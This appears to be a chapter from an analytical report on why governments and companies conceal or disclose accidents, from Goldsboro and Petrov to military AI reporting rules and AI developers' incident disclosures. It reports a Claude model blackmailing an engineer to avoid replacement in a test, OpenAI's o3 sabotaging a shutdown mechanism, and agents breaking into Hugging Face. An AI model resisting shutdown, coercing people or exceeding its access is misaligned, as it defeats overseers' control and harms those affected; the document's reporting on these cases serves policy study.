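| Case | Disclosure lag | Who exposed it | Was harm continuing? | Could anyone punish the culprit? | Was a remedy ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 13 days (public, through the returning crew) | Crew and *Yomiuri Shimbun* | Yes | No | No | Test ban treaty after nine years |
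| Kyshtym, 1957 | Nearly 32 years (public) | Medvedev, in 1976 | Mostly over by the admission | No | Governments had already adopted it | No new international rule |
| Tobacco, 1950s–1994 | About 30 years (public) | A paralegal, then the courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | US settlement in 1998, convention in 2003 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 13 years (public) | Émigré press and US government | No | Unlikely, as the Soviet state had gone | No | Voluntary data exchange, short-lived visits |
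| Chernobyl, 1986 | Under three days (public) | Swedish nuclear plant | Yes | Yes, by Moscow | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| SARS, 2002–03 | 40 days (WHO); Beijing's true figures later | Jiang Yanyong | Yes | Yes, by Beijing | Largely | New Health Regulations in 2005 |
| Volkswagen, 2008–15 | About seven years (regulators) | West Virginia University | Yes | Yes | Partly | Penalties, tougher EU oversight in 2018 |
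| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Seven days (WHO); spread between people later | Doctors' leaked messages | Yes | Only by Beijing | Yes, from 2021 | Minor amendments in 2024 |

How long a secret is kept predicts very little about whether its exposure will lead to stronger rules. The tobacco companies kept theirs for decades and its exposure still seriously damaged them, while Chinese officials hid the facts about COVID-19 for days or weeks and the rules barely changed. It matters more whether the harm is still happening when the secret comes out, as it was with cigarettes and diesel fumes but not at Sverdlovsk.

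Governments respond faster when someone has already drafted a remedy. They turned existing guidelines into the Chernobyl conventions within five months of the accident. After Castle Bravo, they had no agreed way to police a nuclear test ban and took nine years to conclude one.

Stronger rules are also easier to adopt when they don't require the culprit's consent. American courts could punish Volkswagen, and European legislators could tighten its supervision, whether or not the company agreed. But a treaty on nuclear tests needed the agreement of the United States to be of any use, and it was an American test that had exposed the fishermen to fallout.

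COVID-19 fits this account least well. The concealment was exposed within days, the harm was enormous and still growing, and the Independent Panel had proposed remedies by May 2021, yet governments rejected the two that dealt with concealment. China's influence cannot fully explain this, because many other governments did not want WHO inspectors either.

The other international cases suggest that a proposal may need to be acceptable to governments for themselves as well as for the offender, and that such a proposal was missing here. After a cover-up, governments have mostly accepted duties to report but refused visits by inspectors. They tested nuclear weapons underground for decades after 1963 because they could not agree on inspections. Neither the Chernobyl conventions nor the 2005 Health Regulations require inspections, and the biological weapons protocol, which would have required them,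 failed.

That refinement is based on the COVID-19 result, so the pandemic cannot also count as evidence for it. States also do not always resist inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives inspectors wide rights of entry, and nobody had to expose a hidden accident to bring it about.

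## Military accidents kept secret, from the Cold War to AI

Governments are especially reluctant to let inspectors into military sites, and they can lawfully keep accidents there secret by classifying information about them. Classifying information means marking it as secret because its release could harm national security. Anyone who then discloses it without permission may be committing a crime. Officials can hide an accident this way without lying, and the secrecy can outlast the careers of everyone involved.

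A 2009 order by President Barack Obama set time limits for most American secrets. The official who classified a document usually had to choose a release date within ten years, or within 25 if the subject was sensitive. Most historically valuable documents were automatically declassified after 25 years, but agencies could exempt subjects such as weapons technology and intelligence sources. Data on the design of nuclear weapons come under the Atomic Energy Act, which has no time limit. Obama's order also barred officials from classifying information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment. This ban is hard to enforce because a report that embarrasses an air force often also contains information useful to an enemy.

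### Goldsboro, 1961: a famous crash and a secret memo

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Three of its eight crew died. The Pentagon kept such bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The crash was public knowledge, but *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* recounts that the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

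One of the bombs had opened its parachute and started to arm itself. It was about 260 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote a secret two-page memo about the accident. He found that three of the four safety devices had failed and that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough to carry on airborne alert. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian published it in September 2013, 52 years after the crash.

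The physicist Ralph Lapp had already claimed in a 1962 book that five of the bomb's six safety devices had failed, and Jones wrote his memo partly to correct him. But Lapp had got the bomb's power wrong, and his readers had no official document to weigh against the Air Force's denial. The public and policymakers learned of the crash at the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, but only insiders knew how close it had come to being much worse.

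Prompt disclosure might have ended the flights of nuclear-armed B-52s earlier. An official admission in 1961 would have given Congress, and allies whose territory the bombers crossed, a specific demand to make. The Air Force could have kept the bombers ready on runways instead, a simple change that did not need Soviet consent. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that the flights continued for seven more years. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, and the Pentagon stopped the flights after another crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

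But many Americans feared a Soviet attack more than an accident, and the Berlin crisis that summer would have strengthened the Air Force's case for flying. An international agreement is less likely still, since even after Chernobyl, governments did not require each other to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

Unlike the Goldsboro crash, which left wreckage, a false alarm on a computer leaves nothing for outsiders to find. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its screens showed five American missiles approaching. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and because ground radar showed none.

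A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches, according to Russia Matters, and the Soviet military had the computer program rewritten. History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* describes how Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork, since a reward would have meant admitting that the system had failed. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s. Accounts differ on how close it came to causing a war, because Soviet commanders might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack before acting.

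In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Moscow is not known to have told Washington about Petrov's alarm, and it had strong reasons not to. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Europe. Disclosure would also have revealed that Soviet satellites could not reliably tell a missile from a cloud. That might have made Western leaders more careful about alarming Moscow, but it might also have made Soviet commanders feel more exposed and act more quickly.

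False alarms in the United States give some idea of what publicity could achieve. In November 1979 and June 1980, American warning computers wrongly reported Soviet attacks, and the press soon found out. Two senators investigated, and the military set up a separate site for testing the system's software, but no treaty followed. The Soviet military repaired its own program without publicity, so disclosure in 1983 would probably have had only a modest benefit, allowing outsiders to ask whether the repair worked and what else was wrong.

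### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The public learned much faster about two failures of the Patriot, an American air defence system, during the invasion of Iraq. On 22 March 2003 (some accounts say the 23rd), a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another battery killed an American navy pilot. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists both shootings, although the Patriot was designed in the 1970s and its software followed fixed rules. The database files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under both incidents.

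The Patriot's computers classify the objects its radar detects and show the operators a symbol for each. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado inquiry, the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be heading straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired.

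Within a month, the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quoted Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asking why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft when the coalition controlled the skies. The British inquiry took about a year, and both governments announced their findings on 14 May 2004.

The victims' nationality helps explain this openness. The British government had to account to two families for deaths that an ally had caused, and it held its own inquiry, so Washington could not have kept the deaths secret. Britain was slower to disclose some of its own accidents. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, a British inquiry into friendly fire on a Royal Marine landing craft finished in December 2003, but the report was published 26 months later. But the navy pilot's death also became public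 quickly, even though the shooters and the victim were both American, because deaths are hard to hide whatever the victims' nationality. If the battery had misread the Tornado and not fired, the same fault might have left only a log entry.

Investigators could not attribute the Tornado's loss to the software or the battery's crew alone. The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado* lists the contributing causes the minister gave, including a failure in the jet's identification equipment, overly broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and weak rules on when to fire. FlightGlobal adds the crew's training and notes that the battery was operating on its own. US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Much of the fault therefore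 lay with whoever wrote the computer's criteria and the crew's rules, since both had been followed.

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot a "substantial success", as MIT Technology Review reported, but wanted operators to have more control. The shootings led to changes within the armed forces but no new international rule. They harmed only the coalition's own airmen, and the two governments could deal with them privately as allies.

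### Why a rival may also stay silent

A foreign intelligence service may detect an accident that a government has classified, but it often has its own reasons to keep quiet. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain why saying nothing may seem best to a state that catches another breaking an international rule. If it publishes an intercepted call or a satellite picture, the offender learns how it was caught and takes more care next time. If it accuses the offender without the evidence, other governments may not believe it.

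Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can solve this problem if it keeps secrets well. A state gives the body evidence in confidence, the body's experts check it against what they already know, and the body can then demand an inspection or announce a conclusion without revealing the source. One of their examples is the prosecution of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, where prosecutors often needed intelligence agencies to help them find mass graves or prove who had given orders.

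*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) examined the known cases of states seeking nuclear weapons. It found that member states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once the agency could better protect that intelligence, and that the number of undeclared nuclear sites fell. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so better secrecy may not be the only cause.

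Confidential channels give countries with the best spies influence over the body that receives their intelligence, because those countries choose what to show it. Outsiders cannot check the body's conclusions, and a channel cannot force the accused state to cooperate. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. The agency demanded an inspection, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

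The theory fits Sverdlovsk well, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no agency that could examine the American intelligence in confidence. The CIA kept quiet about Kyshtym to avoid a domestic argument, but a confidential report to the IAEA might have avoided it too.

The theory is harder to apply to military AI. It concerns violations, and governments have agreed on few international rules specifically about military AI that an accident could violate. No international body is responsible for receiving secret evidence about such accidents. An intelligence service that saw a rival's targeting software fail would also have a reason to stay silent even if it could share the evidence confidentially, because its own armed forces might want to exploit the fault.

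### Reporting rules for military AI

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its maker, so it also covers a private contractor's targeting software. If the system also has a civilian use, the Act applies to that use. A company that would have to report a serious incident with a hospital's AI system has no duty under the Act to report the failure of a purely military one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence. More than fifty governments have endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but it is not binding and does not commit them to reporting accidents.

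In the United States, the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed one for the Pentagon in May 2026. Its draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require prompt reports to a designated Pentagon official whenever an AI system

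- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- seriously degrades a mission's performance or reliability; or
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last item covers near misses, so it would include an AI equivalent of Petrov's alarm. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without being punished for the report alone. For the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system. Each year from 2027 to 2031, it would tell Congress's defence committees how many reports it had received and the patterns in them. The annual report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

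The reporting would be confidential, and the draft would not require the Pentagon to tell the public or a foreign government about any particular accident. Wiley Rein also doubted that the draft protected contractors enough, and warned that they might become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but Congress had not enacted it by early December. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

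In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the GAO, reported that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

A reporting rule also depends on someone recognising that AI was involved. Suppose software recommends a target, an officer approves it within seconds, and the building turns out to be a school. The unit could record this as the officer's mistake, a failure of the model, bad intelligence or the result of enemy deception, and more than one of these might be true. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, what data it had received and what the officer saw on the screen. The House draft sensibly provides for access to logs and model information, and it does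 not require anyone to settle who was at fault before reporting. Outsiders would have none of this evidence, and an armed force that did not want to question an expensive system could blame the operator, as the Soviet delegation did after Chernobyl.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy is justified. If the Pentagon had published the exact criteria by which a Patriot recognises an anti-radiation missile, an enemy could have designed a missile that didn't meet them. A detailed account of how an AI system misreads images would show an enemy how to fool it, and the armed forces might need months to retrain or replace the model. Secrecy can also help investigators find the truth. After a serious crash, the US Air Force runs a safety investigation, which it keeps confidential so that witnesses will admit mistakes. It normally also runs a separate inquiry whose report it can release.

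These arguments justify withholding details for a time, but seldom justify hiding the fact that an accident happened. The British government named the main causes of the Tornado's loss while Patriots were still in service, but left out the technical settings. The US Air Force could likewise have admitted in 1961, without publishing the wiring, that a bomb's safety devices had failed. Partial disclosure is harder for a false alarm like Petrov's, because the fact that the warning system does not work properly is both embarrassing and militarily useful.

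American courts sometimes reject general appeals to security. In a 2025 case summarised by the Justice Department (2025), a federal judge ruled that intelligence officials could not withhold records just by stating in general terms that releasing them would reveal sources and methods.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced AI models before release. The White House finalised it that summer but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Officially, companies take part voluntarily. In a court filing, the non-profit Protect Democracy (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process that determines which models the government reviews. The group sued for the documents on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

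The government agreed later that month to a process for handling the request but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) in a letter of 30 October, citing national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice, among other grounds. Twenty-eight of the records identify "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its release. Another is the seven-page framework itself.

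There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, and for protecting companies' customer lists. The case for withholding every line of a seven-page framework is weaker. The refusal is not known to conceal an accident. But while the text is secret, the public cannot tell whether a company must report a dangerous failure during testing, or whether the government would have to tell anyone else.

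## Why AI developers conceal or publicize bad news, 2023 to 2026

Unlike an armed force, a company cannot classify its accidents, but it can say nothing where no law requires a report. Whether that works depends on what outsiders infer from the silence. Economists studied this long before there were AI developers, mostly to find out when companies will tell investors bad news.

### When silence gives a company away

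In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that withholding bad news should not work, because people will take silence as a bad sign. Suppose ten AI developers have each tested a model for dangerous behaviour, and everyone knows it. The developer with the best result publishes it. Outsiders then assume that the other nine did worse, so the developer with the second-best result publishes too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the argument as "compelling and intuitive".

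Unraveling happens only if publishing costs little, outsiders can check what the company publishes, and they know that it has something to disclose. In 1985 Ronald Dye analyzed what happens when the last condition fails. Investors cannot tell a company that is hiding an accident from one that has had none, so they value both slightly lower, and the company with the accident loses less value than it would if investors knew.

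For example, suppose an incident can cost a company any amount up to $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and outsiders will never discover it on their own. If investors think there is an 80% chance that an incident has happened, the company will disclose losses below $50 million and hide larger ones. When it says nothing, investors estimate a two-thirds chance that it is hiding a loss, which would average $75 million, so they value it at $50 million less than if they knew there had been no incident. A company that has lost more than $50 million therefore does better by staying silent. If investors think the chance of an incident is only 10%, the company will hide any loss above about $5 million.

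AI developers are probably closer to the 10% case, since outsiders seldom have a particular reason to suspect that a model has misbehaved inside a company. A developer can also avoid finding out about problems, so that it has nothing to disclose. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. Badly written laws can encourage this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to skip its risk assessments or do them badly if it has to report only what they turn up and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

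Companies may also stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants to hear. News that an AI agent broke out of its test environment might alarm a regulator but impress a customer looking for a capable agent.

### What hidden cyberattacks cost companies

Cyberattacks are a good test of Dye's idea, because investors usually cannot see them. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarises their 2018 study of 276 attacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack on its own initiative or as soon as outsiders discovered it. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider discovered it. In the rest, the company said the attack had been too minor to matter. Share prices fell by about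 0.7% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month after outsiders discovered a hidden one.

Suppose that admitting an attack would certainly cost a company 0.7% of its value, while hiding it would cost 3.6% if the truth came out and nothing if it didn't. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of hiding it would be 0.36%. Hiding it would have a lower expected cost than admitting it whenever the chance of exposure was below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6).

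This figure understates the incentive to hide a serious attack, because the attacks companies hid were worse than those they disclosed. By the companies' own estimates, the damage averaged 1.8% of market value for hidden attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, though only 32 companies across both groups gave an estimate. A company that admitted a severe attack would probably lose more than 0.7%. If it would lose 2.5%, hiding the attack would have the lower expected loss as long as the chance of exposure was below about 69%.

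Some of the 3.6% does seem to be a penalty for the concealment. After controlling for the damage, the study found that hiding an attack was associated with a further fall of about 2.3% within days of its discovery, but this estimate too is based on a few dozen companies. The study also could not include attacks that nobody discovered, where hiding worked best.

Amir, Levi and Livne suspect that companies hide cyberattacks mainly because they fear lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosed attack. Yet companies in their sample with the highest risk of lawsuits were more likely to disclose, perhaps because investors can also sue over a cover-up. Companies that hid attacks also had fewer stock analysts following them (about ten on average, compared with fourteen) and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls.

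### Uber, Cruise and OpenAI

In October 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and about 600,000 of the taxi company's drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, and Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the agency about how the company encrypted its data. According to the Ninth Circuit's judgment in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which Sullivan helped to draft. Uber presented the theft as research under a scheme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. Sullivan told the chief executive but not the general counsel. He also approved new statements assuring the FTC that the data was encrypted, although the hackers had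 found some that was not.

The breach stayed secret for just over a year. In autumn 2017 Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach. Like Yeltsin in 1992, he was new to the job and could blame other people for the cover-up, so the admission harmed him less than it would have harmed his predecessor.

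A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and in 2023 a judge gave him three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. His appeals ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026)). The conviction is a fairly narrow warning to security chiefs, because Sullivan misled an agency during an investigation and covered up a crime by hackers. Someone who hid a fault in their own company's AI model, with no investigation under way and no hacking involved, would have less to fear from either charge.

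When Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, reported a crash to federal road-safety officials, it left out that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, recounts a video call the next morning in which Cruise employees tried to show the officials a recording. The part with the dragging failed to play, and the employees did not describe it. They also left it out of that afternoon's written report. Cruise sent the officials the full video the same day, but it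 did not correct its report, even in an update ten days after the crash.

California suspended Cruise's licence for driverless cars. Fortune (2024) reported that the company lost most of its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. The federal road-safety agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years.

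The fines did Cruise far less harm than the loss of its licence. It is hard to say how much of the reaction was to the crash and how much to Cruise's failure to mention the dragging. Hiding the dragging made no sense as a calculation, because Cruise itself had given the regulator the evidence. People who have just learned of a disaster may not weigh probabilities at all, and the economists' models don't account for this.

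OpenAI kept a security breach from the public and is not known to have been penalized for it. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, fifteen months after the meeting, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

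The executives' reasons had some merit, but OpenAI decided by itself that no foreign state was involved, when the FBI was much better placed to check. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. Most of what deterred other companies from hiding a breach did not apply to OpenAI, because it had no listed shares to fall in price and, since the hacker took no customer data, no customers to notify.

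### Why publish alarming test results?

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, a report on how the model behaved in safety tests. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in an invented company and let it read the company's emails, which showed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model had to either accept being replaced or resort to manipulation. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the headlines were about blackmail and that some people on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and the company.

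A company might publish such a result to build a reputation for safety, which may win over cautious customers and officials. Publication can also influence other companies. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company wanted to put "pressure on all the labs" and called this a "race to the top". If rivals or lawmakers adopt Anthropic's practices as the standard, Anthropic will already meet it. Openness probably also helps with recruitment, since many researchers who worry about AI would rather work where they can publish their findings. A company whose staff already know about an alarming result may prefer to announce and explain it rather than have a newspaper report it first, as happened to OpenAI in 2024.

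Kierans and colleagues add a legal reason. American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, not by what everyone else in the industry does. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a radio, although few tugboats had one. Careful records of tests can help a developer show that it behaved reasonably. But they can also prove that it knew of a danger and went ahead, which is how the tobacco companies' papers hurt them in court.

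Admitting a test result is also much less risky for a company than admitting an accident. The engineer and the affair in the blackmail test were fictional, so nobody had a claim against Anthropic. The company's report of the test is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave after real harm.

Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos Preview, a powerful model that it announced in 2026 but did not release publicly, are a somewhat better guide. The company ran a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during real, monitored use within the company. This admission showed that the company's review had missed something.

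### The charge of marketing

Critics say that such disclosures are advertising, because a frighteningly capable model is also worth paying for. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has some sympathy with this view in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He notes that Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, then two months later released Fable, a version of it with added safeguards.

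Others think Anthropic wants regulation that will burden its competitors. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about building powerful systems "that we do not fully understand". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Ingram, *Anthropic's new Mythos model*). He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that were hurting start-ups.

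Both charges have reasonable answers. A model can be too dangerous to release without safeguards and acceptable with them, so the release of Fable does not prove that the first warning was false. The state laws on reporting AI incidents apply to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and few of these developers are start-ups. Outsiders have also found troubling behaviour in models whose makers had not publicized it. In the same month as the blackmail report, the research group Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

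The critics may still be right about Anthropic's motives, because a company can profit from saying something true. Self-interest matters more to the choice of what to publish. A developer that wanted only publicity would gladly report that its model was very good at hacking, but would be less keen to report that its own staff had been careless. Anthropic has published some unflattering news like this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the company's risk reports, but in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he found that its 186-page report of August 2026 revealed mistakes and other alarming information that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". He cautioned that this assumes the company is not leaving out the worst.

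### Do candid companies suffer for it?

In July 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published a summary of how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena argue that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that come forward will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Journalists and legislators can ask only about incidents they know of, so a developer that said nothing about a similar accident would get no questions and might even look safer.

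Some developers have become less open. Stanford HAI, a university institute that scores AI companies on transparency, ranked Meta first and OpenAI second in 2023. By 2025, Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last among the six companies it had scored every year. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. Goldman feared that the backlash against Anthropic would make other companies more secretive, but the backlash cannot have started the trend. Before the blackmail became public, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report on the model only weeks later, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. Competition and the work of writing a long report before a launch would explain those lapses just as well.

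The most serious case of a company possibly suffering for its candour came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend them worldwide. Some technologists blamed the company's own warnings for the ban. A Financial Times analysis, in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and its chief executive that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive.

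The government gave a different reason for the ban. DW reports that officials cited jailbreaking, the use of prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules, and that Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models had it too. If Anthropic was right, the government may have singled it out because of its talk of danger. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had just released unusually powerful models, which would have worried officials whatever the company had said. The reason remains unclear, but other developers could easily read the ban as a warning to say less.

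Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, concludes that governments should avoid automatic punishment. He told Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, that the worst outcome would be companies hiding flaws because a report might lead to penalties or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls. A carmaker may learn of a faulty part before its customers or the regulator can, so it needs a reason to come forward and has to expect consequences if it doesn't. Leniency alone would not provide those consequences. Cruise's crime was filing a false report, and prosecutors treated the company more leniently because it later investigated itself and published its findings.

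Developers could also agree to report incidents regularly, so that no single report stood out. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a framework for disclosing cases in which its models had acted against the company's intentions during training, testing or use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, replied that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that a change in the law would last longer. A voluntary scheme leaves the company to decide how much to disclose and in what form. In August, OpenAI had released new details of the Hugging Face attack without publishing a blog post or written report, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026).

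### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic filed plans for a stock market listing in June 2026, days before the ban, and hoped to raise tens of billions of dollars. A listing makes concealment riskier, because shareholders can sue a company for misleading them. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+, and kept it quiet for months. When the news came out, its parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $50 billion in market value, according to Carrier Management (2022), though technology shares were falling generally that month. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 an appeal court found a "strong inference" that Alphabet's chief executive and his successor had known of the problem and intentionally concealed it from investors. Analysts also watch listed companies, and in the cyberattack study, companies followed by more analysts were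 less likely to hide an attack.

But a stock-market listing also makes candour more expensive. Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in June. If its shares reacted as those in the cyberattack study did, admitting an incident would cost its owners nearly $7 billion, and having a hidden one exposed would cost them about $35 billion. The study dealt with ordinary data breaches at much smaller companies, so these sums only indicate the rough scale. Governments can add to the cost. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers worldwide adopting their best models, so a disclosure that prompted another ban could hurt shareholders far more than the incident itself. Company lawyers will probably want to review the next risk report before it is published, and they are unlikely to make it more candid.

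Shareholder lawsuits would do little to reveal near misses. Securities law protects investors, so it deals with facts that would affect the value of a share. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and does no damage, the company can plausibly say that the event did not affect its finances, as companies did for nearly a third of the cyberattacks that Amir, Levi and Livne examined.

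## Whistleblowers, leakers and defectors

Employees who deal with a near miss at an AI company know what happened, though investors may never hear of it. Hidden incidents often come out because an insider tells someone. A whistleblower reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, a leaker gives information to the press without permission, and a defector takes a government's secrets to another country.

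Outsiders then have to decide whether to believe a story they can rarely check. Documents help most, because readers don't have to trust the person who supplied them. Merrell Williams was a paralegal with no expertise in nicotine, but nobody could dismiss the tobacco company memos he had copied. An insider without documents depends on rank and on other witnesses. Jiang Yanyong was a senior army surgeon, and his colleagues confirmed his figures on SARS. Medvedev was a biochemist with no papers from the nuclear industry, so experts found his account of Kyshtym easy to dismiss. The insider's location also matters, because authorities can more easily punish someone within their reach. Medvedev wrote from exile, but Li Wenliang was still in Wuhan, and the police reprimanded him within days of his warning.

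### Two defectors from the Soviet germ weapons programme

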